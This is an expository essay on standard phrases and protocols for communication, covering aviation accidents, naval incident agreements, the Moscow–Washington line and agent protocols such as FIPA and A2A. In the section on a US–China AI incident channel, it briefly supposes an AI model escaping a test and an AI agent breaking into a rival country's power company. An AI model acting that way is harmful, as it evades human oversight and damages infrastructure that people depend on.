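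Adapting to the other side can fail when both sides do it. The Japanese managers could move towards the American style because the Americans kept to it. If two agents both adapt, the direct one may start to hint as the indirect one starts to speak plainly, and each will again misjudge how much the other has left unsaid. They would do better to agree beforehand that a refusal must contain the word "refuse".

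## Standard phrases in aviation and shipping

Pilots and air traffic controllers work for different employers, often have different first languages, and may have only seconds to understand each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore publishes fixed phrases for their routine messages. Accidents on Tenerife in 1977 and near New York in 1990 influenced these rules.

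### "We are now at take-off"

On 27 March 1977, a bomb closed Las Palmas airport in the Canary Islands, and many flights landed on nearby Tenerife instead. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so two Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from Pan Am, had to taxi along the runway. The KLM aircraft turned round at the far end while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing towards it, and low cloud hid both from the tower.

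A crew waiting to take off needs two permissions. A route clearance gives the course to fly after take-off, and a take-off clearance allows the crew to go. *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, quotes the radio messages. The KLM copilot reported that the aircraft was "ready for takeoff" and waiting for its clearance. The controller replied with a route clearance that began "you are cleared to the Papa beacon" and included a right turn "after takeoff". The copilot repeated the route and added that they were "now at take-off". The captain started to take off while the copilot was still speaking.

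The copilot apparently meant that the aircraft was taking off, but the controller thought it was in position and waiting. The controller's reading was natural, since hardly any of the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators realised that the aircraft was moving when they first listened to the recording together.

The controller answered "Okay", and about two seconds later told the crew to stand by for take-off. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The overlapping messages caused a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit that made both hard to hear. "Okay" can mean "I heard you" or "you may go", and nobody could ask the KLM crew how they had understood it, because they all died. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, calls the word incorrect but irrelevant, since the take-off had begun about six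 and a half seconds earlier. The word came too late to affect the captain's decision to go, but a controller who had understood the copilot could have used those seconds to order the aircraft to stop.

"Cleared" probably did more damage than either phrase. The FAA concludes that the crew mistook the route clearance for permission to take off. The Spanish investigators mainly blame the captain for taking off without clearance, and list "inadequate language" only as a contributing factor. Aviation Safety Network quotes a different finding, which blames a misunderstanding that arose because both sides used "usual terminology". The two findings are compatible, since ambiguous words can explain why the captain started the takeoff but not why he continued it. After the noise stopped, the KLM crew could hear the Pan Am crew promise to report when they were clear of the runway. The flight engineer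 asked whether the other aircraft was still there, and the captain dismissed the question. The aircraft collided about 13 seconds later, killing 583 people.

The captain was also under pressure from worsening visibility and a new Dutch law under which he could be prosecuted for exceeding his crew's permitted hours. The Pan Am crew had missed the exit the controller told them to take. Better phrases would have removed only some of these causes.

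### "We need priority"

On 25 January 1990, bad weather and heavy traffic kept Avianca flight 52, from Colombia, circling for a total of 77 minutes before it could approach New York's Kennedy airport. According to the US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), the first officer told a controller at about 8:45 p.m., "I think we need priority". Asked how long the aircraft could wait, he said about five minutes, then added that it could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport, because "we run out of fuel now".

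A second controller, who was arranging the approach by telephone, did not hear the remark about Boston. He told the next control unit only that the aircraft could wait five more minutes. The controllers took "priority" as a request to leave the holding pattern soon, and believed they had met it when they cleared the aircraft towards Kennedy. The crew believed that the controllers knew how little fuel they had. About 25 minutes after the request, the flight engineer said, "they are giving us priority", but the aircraft was getting routine treatment, including a full circle to keep it clear of other traffic.

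The aircraft hit wind shear and missed its first approach. The captain told the first officer to declare an emergency, but the first officer radioed only that they were running out of fuel. When the captain asked whether he had done so, the first officer said he had already passed the message on. A controller then asked whether a route taking them 15 miles out was "fine with you and your fuel", and the first officer replied, "I guess so". The engines began to fail six minutes later. The crash killed 73 of the 158 people on board.

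The pilots and the controllers both had written grounds for how they interpreted "priority". A Boeing bulletin advised crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that instructors trained by Boeing came away thinking that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. The controllers' handbook defined priority as "precedence, established by order of urgency or importance", which left open how urgent a request was. Controllers said the words that would bring an immediate response were "Mayday", "pan" and "emergency". *New Disclosure in Inquiry On Avianca Plane Crash* (1990) reports testimony that the airline did not train its crews to use specific words for low fuel.

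The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to communicate an emergency in time. It listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel, poor traffic management, and the crew's failure to consult the airline's dispatchers as contributing factors. It also thought the captain's limited English had probably kept him from noticing what the first officer left out. But the aircraft flew for another 47 minutes after the first officer said it could not reach Boston, so a word that controllers were required to act on might well have saved it.

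### Words with one job

After Tenerife, the Spanish investigators recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances. Under ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007), controllers may use it only to give permission to take off or to cancel that permission. In every other message they say "departure" or "airborne". With this rule, the Tenerife controller would have given a right turn "after departure", and could not have said "stand by for take-off". A crew that catches only part of that second phrase may hear "take-off" and miss "stand by".

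All Clear's *ICAO Standard Phraseology*, a European guide for airline pilots, also reserves "cleared" on the airport surface for permission to take off or land. It says controllers will always issue a take-off clearance separately.

ICAO also replaces "okay" with several words that each have a fixed meaning.

| Reply | What it tells the sender |
|---|---|
| ROGER | I have received your whole message |
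| WILCO | I understand and will comply |
| AFFIRM | Yes |
| UNABLE | I cannot comply (normally followed by a reason) |
| STANDBY | Wait for my call; this is neither approval nor refusal |

The supplier's "Noted" in the flour case could have meant any of the first three. ICAO forbids pilots from answering "roger" to a question that needs a yes or no, or to an instruction they must repeat back.

### Readback

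In a readback, the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can correct any mistakes. Pilots must read back route clearances, every permission to enter, cross, land on or take off from a runway, and instructions about height, heading and speed. ICAO makes readback requirements stricter where a misunderstanding would be more dangerous. Pilots end each readback with their call sign, which lets the controller check that the right aircraft is responding. If a controller gives an altimeter setting of 1003 and the pilot repeats 1013, the controller says "negative, I say again" and gives the correct figure.

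Readback catches misheard numbers well but can miss a misunderstanding of what the words permit. The KLM copilot repeated his route while the captain was already acting on a permission the message did not contain. If a controller had repeated "priority" to the Avianca crew, the controller would have confirmed the word without learning what they meant by it. Pilots can also repeat an instruction correctly and then do something else. All Clear lists this among the most common causes of European "level busts", in which an aircraft leaves its assigned height.

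### Emergency words and language tests

A pilot who needs immediate help begins the radio call with "Mayday", preferably said three times. "Pan pan" marks a problem that affects safety but does not need immediate assistance. A Mayday message takes precedence over all other radio traffic, and a pan message over everything except a Mayday. Controllers therefore know from these words how serious the problem is and how they have to respond.

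Fuel phrases took longer to standardise. According to *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012), a briefing from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, "minimum fuel" was understood differently around the world until ICAO fixed its meaning in November 2012, more than 22 years after the Avianca crash. It now means that the aircraft is committed to a particular airport and that further delay could cut into its final reserve, which for a jet is normally 30 minutes of flying. It does not entitle the crew to priority. A crew that calculates it will land with less than the reserve must declare "Mayday fuel", according to *Fuel*, a reference page on fuel regulations.

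Avianca 52 would have landed from its first approach with about nine minutes of fuel left. Under the current rule, a crew that calculated this correctly would have to declare an emergency before leaving the holding pattern, even if the situation did not feel urgent.

But publishing a definition did not ensure that everyone used it. EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation regulator, noted that EU law did not yet require the new calls and urged airlines to adopt them anyway. Transport Malta's *In Flight Fuel Management* (2018) said incident reports showed that pilots and controllers frequently misunderstood and misused "minimum fuel".

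Fixed phrases cannot cover every problem, so ICAO also requires pilots and controllers to be able to discuss unexpected ones. It adopted stronger language requirements in 2003, after accidents including a 1996 collision near Delhi. Examiners rate pronunciation, grammar, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction on a six-level scale. International crews and their controllers need at least level 4 in every skill, so a large vocabulary cannot make up for poor comprehension.

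### Saying the force aloud at sea

In 2001, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted its Standard Marine Communication Phrases, which are in simplified English. International rules require deck officers on larger ships to be able to use them. The phrases include eight message markers that a speaker can put before a message to show what kind of message it is.

| Marker | What the speaker is doing | Example |
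|---|---|---|
| INSTRUCTION | Giving an order, with legal authority to do so | Do not cross the fairway |
| ADVICE | Making a recommendation that the hearer may decline | Anchor further north |
| WARNING | Reporting a danger | There is a wreck ahead of you |
| INFORMATION | Reporting a fact | A ferry is leaving the harbour |
| QUESTION | Asking for information | What is your draught? |
| ANSWER | Replying to a question | My draught is seven metres |
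| REQUEST | Asking for something the ship needs | I require two tugs |
| INTENTION | Announcing the ship's own next manoeuvre | I will reduce my speed |

"You should anchor further north" could be an order or a suggestion, and the hearer would have to guess which from the speaker's tone or position. If a marker labels the message as one or the other, the captain knows whether refusing is allowed. The standard also discourages "may", "might", "could" and "can", whose force is often unclear. For instance, "you may enter" can grant permission or describe a possibility, so the standard wording is "you have permission to enter".

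The markers do not separate every kind of force. The bakery chain's remark about buying elsewhere concerned its own next action, so the nearest marker would be INTENTION rather than WARNING. A chain threatening to leave could truthfully use the same marker. INTENTION marks what the speaker plans to do, but not whether the speaker is using the plan to pressure the hearer. Ships' crews arranging to pass safely seldom need that distinction, but a supplier deciding whether to make concessions does.

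Speakers may also leave the markers out, and there appears to be little published measurement of how often officers use them.

### Whether the phrases work

Recordings give the most direct evidence. In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi and colleagues analysed tapes from American control centres and towers, and found errors in fewer than 1% of pilots' readbacks. Controllers missed some of these errors. At that rate, a controller who heard 200 readbacks an hour could still hear an error or two. The tapes include no similar traffic without standard phrases for comparison.

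Departures from standard phrasing are much more common than these errors. Veronika Prinzo's 1996 analysis of recordings from three American approach-control units found them often among controllers and even more often among pilots. In a 2011 industry survey, 44% of airline pilots reported encountering non-standard phrases at least once per flight. Most departures must therefore be harmless, presumably because pilots and controllers know what to expect and can fill in the meaning. At Tenerife, however, the controller expected the aircraft to wait and so filled in the wrong meaning.

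Accident investigations also support the use of standard phrases. *All Clear* calls communication error the biggest causal factor in European level busts and runway incursions (when an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission). But communication error also includes misheard numbers and correct readbacks followed by the wrong action. *Standard Phraseology*, a reference page for aviation staff, calls ambiguous or non-standard wording a frequent factor in accidents and incidents. These accounts leave out the cases that ended well, so they cannot show how much such wording raises the risk.

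No controlled trial has isolated the effect of standard phrases on accidents, and one would be nearly impossible to run. All the aircraft on a frequency hear one another, so researchers could not easily keep two vocabularies apart. Regulators would be unlikely to exempt some crews from a rule they believe prevents collisions. Accidents are also too rare for a practical trial. If misunderstandings caused one crash in 10 million flights and standard phrases halved that rate, a trial with 200 million flights in each group would average 20 crashes in one and 10 in the other. The trial would need about ten years of the world's airline traffic, and the difference could still be due to chance.

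Comparing accident rates before and after standard phrases were introduced can't isolate their effect, because airlines adopted other safety measures over the same decades. They trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, and airports and aircraft gained better equipment for detecting other traffic. The case for standard phrases therefore rests mostly on the transcripts, which show in unusual detail how crews and controllers misunderstood each other. They strongly support reserving the word "take-off" and requiring crews to declare a fuel emergency explicitly, but they don't show how many accidents either rule has prevented.

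### Where standard phrases run out

ICAO says its phrases cannot cover every situation and expects crews to use plain language for the rest. Crews therefore use plain language in unusual situations, when people are under stress and a mistake is more likely to be serious. One airline captain told the NTSB about foreign pilots with "200-word vocabularies". A pilot who knows so few words may find nothing better than a vague one like "priority".

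Standard phrases can also cause misunderstandings. A controller may tell a pilot to line up "behind" a landing aircraft, meaning after it has passed. According to All Clear, some pilots have taken this as an instruction to get close to the aircraft in front, and jet blast has caused serious incidents. The words "to" and "for" sound like "two" and "four", so controllers put "flight level" or "heading" before the number. ICAO has deleted "go ahead" as an invitation to speak, apparently because a pilot could take it as permission to move.

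National authorities sometimes change a standard phrase to fix a local problem. *Non-Standard Phraseology*, another reference page for aviation staff, says this can improve safety but may confuse visitors who do not know the local version. Controllers also improvise, as when the one who sent Avianca 52 round in a circle told the crew he would have to "spin" them, which is not a standard term.

Almost everyone on these frequencies wants every aircraft to arrive safely, so a receiver seldom has to wonder whether a distress call is a trick. But senders' incentives do not align perfectly with safety. The NTSB considered whether pilots avoid the word "emergency" because they fear a penalty or a written report. Some consequences help keep the word credible, since pilots who could declare an emergency without any might do so to skip a queue. If the consequences are too severe, crews with a real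 emergency may choose a weaker word. Rival navies have also agreed on signals, but they cannot assume this much goodwill.

### What a standard for agents could copy

Standards for AI agents could easily reserve words in the same way. For example, a trading standard could allow "order" only in a message that commits the buyer, and require "enquiry" or "forecast" everywhere else. As with "take-off", the rule would have to cover refusals and cancellations too, so that an agent that processes only part of a message doesn't mistake one for a commitment. Typed messages for software agents can enforce some of this automatically.

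The reply words would also work well between AI agents. With separate replies for receiving, understanding and accepting a message, the bakery chain's agent would have known that it still had no confirmed delivery and should call the wholesaler.

Readback needs more adaptation. A pilot repeats the message exactly as received, which works because the phrases already have agreed meanings. An agent should instead state everything it is about to do. In the flour case, that would have revealed both the wrong quantity and the planned suspension of credit.

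Urgent words should depend on a measurable condition and require a definite response, as "Mayday fuel" does. A customer's agent might use "stock emergency" only when its supplies will run out before the next confirmed delivery, and the supplier's agent would have to answer with a delivery time or a refusal. An agent that hands a case to another should pass on its urgent status, because the controllers who guided Avianca 52 towards Kennedy never received its request for priority or its remark about Boston. If none of the standard messages fits, an agent should be able to explain the situation in ordinary language, and the other agent should have to ask about anything unclear before acting.

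## Agreed signals and direct lines between rival states

Unlike pilots and controllers, rival governments often have reason to doubt each other's honesty. The United States and the Soviet Union still set up a direct line for messages between their leaders and later agreed on signals and rules for their warships.

### The Moscow–Washington line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. The line was a telegraph cable with teleprinters at each end, although films usually show a red telephone.

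Leaders speaking by telephone would have depended on an interpreter working quickly, and might have reacted to a tone of voice or said something they could not take back. A printed message gave the recipient time to consult advisers and left both sides with the same record. Each government wrote in its own language and the recipient's staff translated, so the sender controlled the original wording and the recipient could check it if a particular word mattered.

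According to a well-known account, during the first tests of the Washington–Moscow hotline, the Americans tested the keys by sending "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back", which uses every letter of the alphabet. The Soviet operators received the text intact but mistook it for a message and asked what it meant.

The line carried its first crisis messages in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Premier Alexei Kosygin that American aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have taken the flight for an intervention. Two days later, Kosygin wrote that if Israel did not stop fighting, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". American officials checked the Russian text and confirmed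 that "military" was the right translation, but they still could not tell whether Kosygin meant the threat. Johnson sent ships of the Sixth Fleet towards Syria, where he expected Soviet ships to notice them. The fighting stopped that day, before anyone could test the threat.

In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the direct line to Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Those troops had just killed the head of that government. Carter understood the reply perfectly well and publicly called it false.

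### Rules for warships that follow each other

As the Soviet navy grew in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft increasingly met American ones far from either country's coast. They passed dangerously close, bumped one another and made threatening moves. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes at the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks that March. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

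The agreement requires ships in sight of one another to use signals from the international collision rules, the International Code of Signals or a list that both navies accept. The navies' supplementary signals include one for a ship about to launch aircraft and another that means "received but not understood". According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each side must also normally give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

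The agreement also bans simulated attacks, which, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, include aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. A crew that sees a gun swing towards it cannot know whether the other crew is practising, trying to frighten it or about to fire. Suppose crews see 200 mock attacks for every real one. One aimed gun in 201 is then part of a real attack. If a ban prevents 190 of the mock attacks, the proportion rises to one in 11. Crews have far fewer false alarms but more reason to fear each aimed gun, so a single violation may be more dangerous than it was before the ban.

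### From a hundred incidents a year to forty

Pedrozo reports that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. The figure is second-hand, and he does not say what counted as an incident or who kept count.

Other changes could have reduced the number of incidents. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, note that incidents had already dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969 without an agreement, partly because of American complaints. They rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships. If the count of 100 comes from an unusually bad period, the number would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Relations between the two governments were also improving, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973, which removed one reason for the fleets to meet.

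Both navies also had reasons for restraint. Redden and Saunders think the most important was fear that an incident would escalate, possibly to nuclear war. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that his navy's leaders worried about the maturity and ship-handling of some young commanders. By then, Soviet ships were gathering intelligence off American coasts much as American ships did near the Soviet Union, so each side could harass the other's crews.

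Better evidence that the agreement worked comes from years when relations were bad. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. In 1985, well after relations had worsened again, Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Lehman had an interest in praising an arrangement his navy ran, and most published accounts rely on American sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers saw the same decline in incidents.

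The yearly review probably explains part of it. The navies exchange complaints through their attachés in each capital, and their officers meet once a year to review them. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan four months earlier, and the head of the American navy considered postponing that year's review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing, saying that the Soviets might claim the Americans had broken the agreement and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the most lavish entertainment.

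Three years later, Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The American navy also changed the way its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. These changes are stronger evidence than the annual totals because each can be tied to a particular complaint. Firms whose agents trade with each other could hold similar reviews of messages that caused trouble, even during a dispute.

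Some deliberate interference continued despite the reviews. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy tried to obstruct American and Japanese recovery operations, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

### How close is too close

The agreement tells ships to "remain well clear" of each other but gives no distance. The Soviet Union wanted fixed distances in 1972, and the United States refused. The dispute was still open in 2017, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. That February, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots. American commanders must defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, but they have no agreed point at which a close pass counts as demonstrating it.

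A fixed distance would give both crews the same measurable rule, but a pilot who wanted to intimidate a ship could still fly up to the limit every time. A related 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities defined some of its terms much more precisely. For example, its text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990) defines a laser by the physical properties of its beam.

Better definitions would not have prevented the best-known collisions after 1972. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, where the 1972 agreement did not apply. Each side knew what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether it was lawful. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989 by agreeing on how to interpret the law.

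### The voluntary code of 2014

In April 2014, more than twenty navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It provides standard signals and radio phrases, and advises commanders not to aim weapons at other ships. Unlike the 1972 agreement, it is voluntary. Redden and Saunders observed that its 2003 forerunner was also non-binding and offered no way to settle disputes.

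On 30 September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near a reef in the South China Sea. The Chinese crew radioed in plain English that the American ship would suffer consequences if it did not change course, and the Americans understood the threat. ISEAS (2018), a research institute in Singapore, asked what use the code was if a party could ignore it in the situations it was written for. The question is fair, but one well-publicised failure cannot show how often the code works.

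Redden and Saunders had already argued that the main problem between China and the United States was motive. China regards American surveillance near its coast as hostile and illegal, and it harasses the ships and aircraft to make their missions riskier. Schelling called this kind of tactic a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side raises the risk of an accident so that the other will back off. Clearer signals do little to prevent such encounters, because China creates the danger deliberately as a signal. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but that "we care about national security more".

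Several American officers and academics have proposed a binding agreement with China modelled on the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo opposes this because the two countries interpret the law of the sea in incompatible ways. He also notes that most of the Chinese interference between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies' ships and aircraft, which an agreement between navies would not cover. Another article from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the two countries' existing understandings contain the mechanisms that made the 1972 agreement work. If so, a new agreement would add little unless China became more willing to use those mechanisms.

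### Calls that nobody answers

A direct line is useful only if somebody answers it. After the Hainan collision in 2001, American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, the White House's coordinator for Asia, said that when the Americans tried the crisis line, it rang for hours in an empty room.

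In February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked that day for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said the United States had used force and so had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

In the 2023 case, the refusal was deliberate. When a line rings unanswered, the caller cannot tell whether the other government is refusing to talk, has not decided what to say or has nobody on duty with authority to answer. An agreed reply like a controller's STANDBY would remove some of that doubt without committing the recipient to anything. But a government may prefer to keep its rival uncertain, and better equipment cannot force it to answer.

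China's explanation implies that a state must earn a call through good behaviour. Cifrino took nearly the opposite view in 1980, citing the Soviet violations as a reason to hold the meeting. If governments use a line only when relations are good, it will fail in the crises they built it for.

### A channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The American text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls these "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese text calls them "AI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the presidents had agreed to use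 the American term, but China's announcement did not use it.

Both governments appear to mean the same technology, so the different names probably cause little confusion. "Incident" is harder to interpret because it could mean a model that escapes from a test, a cyberattack by criminals using a model, or a failure in a military system. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen later that month, but neither government appears to have published these details since or reported using the channel.

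US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the meeting that the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The naval record suggests regular meetings would help. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who met every year could compare how each side had classified past incidents, and find out before an emergency that they used "serious" differently.

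Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in a rival country, and the first country's government sends an alert calling this an accident. On a standard form, it could state which system was involved, whether the intrusion was continuing and what it was doing to stop it. But a government that had ordered the intrusion could fill in the form the same way, so the recipient would need evidence it could check for itself, such as the intrusion ending at the stated time.

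An honest sender may also hesitate, because an alert reveals what the sender's models can do and where its controls failed. In 1972, both navies had ships and crews at risk and feared that a collision might escalate, so each had something to gain by explaining its actions. A government that expects accidents only from its rival's models has much less reason to send the first alert.

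## What agent protocols settle and what they leave open

Researchers began standardising messages between software agents in the early 1990s. They labelled each message to show whether it was, for example, a request, a question or a statement. The protocols that firms use now mostly omit such labels. They specify who sent a message, which job it belongs to and how far the work has progressed, but the agents still have to work out what the message means.

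### Messages labelled by force

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of research for the US Defense Department. Each message names its sender and receiver and contains content and a label, such as "tell", for what the sender is doing. Research groups interpreted the labels differently, so KQML split into dialects, and agents from different projects generally could not work together.

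The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this by defining every label in formal logic. Its standard (FIPA, 2002) lists 22 acts, including inform, request, propose, agree and refuse. The only act every agent must support is *not-understood*, which an agent sends when it could not interpret a message and did nothing in response. The agent also gives a reason, which the other side may not understand.

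Under the formal definition, agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement φ when

B(*i*, φ) ∧ ¬B(*i*, Bif(*j*, φ) ∨ Uif(*j*, φ)).

B(*i*, φ) means that *i* believes φ. Bif(*j*, φ) means that *j* already believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif(*j*, φ) means that *j* leans one way without being sure. The sender must therefore believe the statement and not think the receiver already has a view on it. The sender must also want the receiver to believe it. Whether the receiver comes to believe it depends on how much it trusts the sender.

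This definition makes a literal readback awkward. If the supplier's agent replies "You asked for 40 units", it is informing the chain of something it already knows. The *agree* act works better, because an agent that agrees to a request has to restate the action. In FIPA's example, an agent agreeing to deliver a box repeats which box and where it is going, and adds that the job has low priority.

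A formal message can still leave out a unit. In another example, an agent offers "50 boxes of plums for $5", according to the English explanation. The message contains only the equivalent of "sell plum 50" and a price of 5, with no mention of boxes or dollars. The receiver would have to find both in the vocabulary the message names, "fruit-market". If two firms had different versions of that vocabulary, they could exchange a valid message and disagree about the quantity.

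FIPA has no act for warning or threatening. It defines agreeing and proposing as ways of informing the receiver of the sender's intentions, so the purchasing agent would have to send its remark about buying elsewhere as an *inform*. An agent threatening to close the account could use the same label and words. The receiver could tell from the label that the remark was not a question or an order, but not whether it was a warning or a threat.

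### Beliefs that nobody can check

Suppose the supplier accuses the chain of inventing its deadline. Under the definition of *inform*, the chain's agent broke the rules if it did not believe what it wrote. The supplier can easily check that the message has the right form, but it cannot see what the agent believed, and even the agent's developer may be unable to tell. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs and intentions to a program, so nobody could test whether it followed the standard.

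Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that an analyst can work out from the code. A program knows a statement if the statement is true in every state of the system that looks the same to the program as the current one. If a stock counter can read zero only when the storeroom is empty, a program that reads zero knows that the storeroom is empty. This makes the test possible in principle, but the analyst needs a model of the whole system, including the other firm's program, which a rival is unlikely to share. The method would also be very hard to apply to a large language model.

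In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) defined messages by the public commitments they create. At an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the person meant by it. Similarly, an agent that sends an *inform* commits itself to the truth of the statement, and others may hold it to that commitment. Each message involves three claims, shown here for three kinds of message.

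| Message | Claim about the world | Claim about intentions or beliefs | Claim about the right to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The statement is true | The sender believes it | The sender has reason to know it |
| Promise | The sender will do it | The sender intends to do it | The sender is able to do it |
| Request | The receiver is expected to do it | The receiver is expected to intend it | The receiver has agreed to accept such requests |

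The claim about beliefs still cannot be checked directly, but the others often can be. If the chain writes that its stocks run out on the 5th, its warehouse records can show whether that was true. This helps in a dispute between firms, but it does not settle what the commitment covers. A supplier that has committed to delivering 40 units can send 40 tonnes and claim to have met its commitment.

Commitments also fit promises better than threats. The recipient of a promise can usually release the other party from it, but a customer whose supplier threatens to cut off its credit can't end the threat that way. A standard based on commitments would therefore need a separate rule for threats.

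By 2013, researchers in the field broadly agreed that meaning in open systems had to rest on social ideas such as commitment. Nine of them jointly concluded in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for such systems, but they disagreed about what should replace those definitions. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis thought that social commitment alone was not enough, and that any account of communication had to allow for competition and deceit. Singh argued for abandoning a single general language, because the meaning of a message depends on its context and each community of users would need its own standard.

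Amit Chopra also raised a practical problem with commitments. When messages cross in transit, a customer and a merchant may see them in different orders, and the customer may conclude that the merchant has committed to deliver while the merchant concludes that it has not. This can happen even if both define every word alike.

### What A2A fixes

A2A (Agent2Agent) does not define meaning, so it avoids the problem of checking beliefs. Google released it in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports that more than 150 organisations support it and that version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as opaque: they can work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools, and each sees only what its partner declares and sends.

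An agent publishes a card that describes it, and other agents send it messages. The agent may answer directly or open a task, which is a job with an identifier and a recorded status. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, lists the fields.

| Part of A2A | What has a fixed form | What the agents still have to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Provider, version, address, login method, supported features | Descriptions of the agent's skills |
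| Message | Identifier, conversation, task, and whether the client or the server sent it | Whether it is an order, a question, a warning or a threat |
| Message content | Whether it is text, a file, a link or structured data | The words, numbers and units |
| Task | One of nine states, such as submitted, working, completed or rejected | What counts as completing the job |
| Metadata | A place for extra fields | What those fields mean |

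A2A lets the sender choose any fields for structured data, so it isn't necessarily more precise than text. An agent can send "quantity: 40" without a unit, and the message is as valid as one that specifies 25-kilogram sacks. Developers can add stricter rules in an extension, and an agent can state on its card that clients must follow the extension.

MCP, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and data sources rather than to other agents. An MCP tool describes its inputs, so an ordering tool can require a whole number for quantity, but its developer still has to state whether that number counts sacks or pallets. An agent at the other end of an A2A connection might also infer a threat from an order, which a simple ordering tool will not do.

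### One warning sent through A2A

Suppose the purchasing agent sends its original message through A2A. It reads the supplier's card to find the address and login method. The card also lists a skill for taking flour orders, and the skill's description may or may not mention that the supplier counts in pallets. The agent sends the request for "40 units soon" and the remark about buying elsewhere as ordinary text. The supplier's software can check that the sender is allowed to send messages and that every required field is present, and the message passes both checks.

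If the supplier's agent opens a task, the chain can at least follow its progress. The state "submitted" means only that the supplier has received and acknowledged the request, so the chain would not mistake it for a confirmed delivery. But an A2A server can also reply with a single message and no task. Ghumare tells developers to treat such a message as a complete answer. The chain would then receive only "Noted", and its agent could again mistake that for a confirmed delivery.

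Even "completed" could mislead the chain if the supplier's agent marked the task completed once it had entered the order, while the purchasing agent took this to mean that the flour was ready. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, made the same objection to older protocols that specified only the order of messages. Two parties can follow the permitted order and still interpret the messages differently, unless their designers have separately agreed on the meanings.

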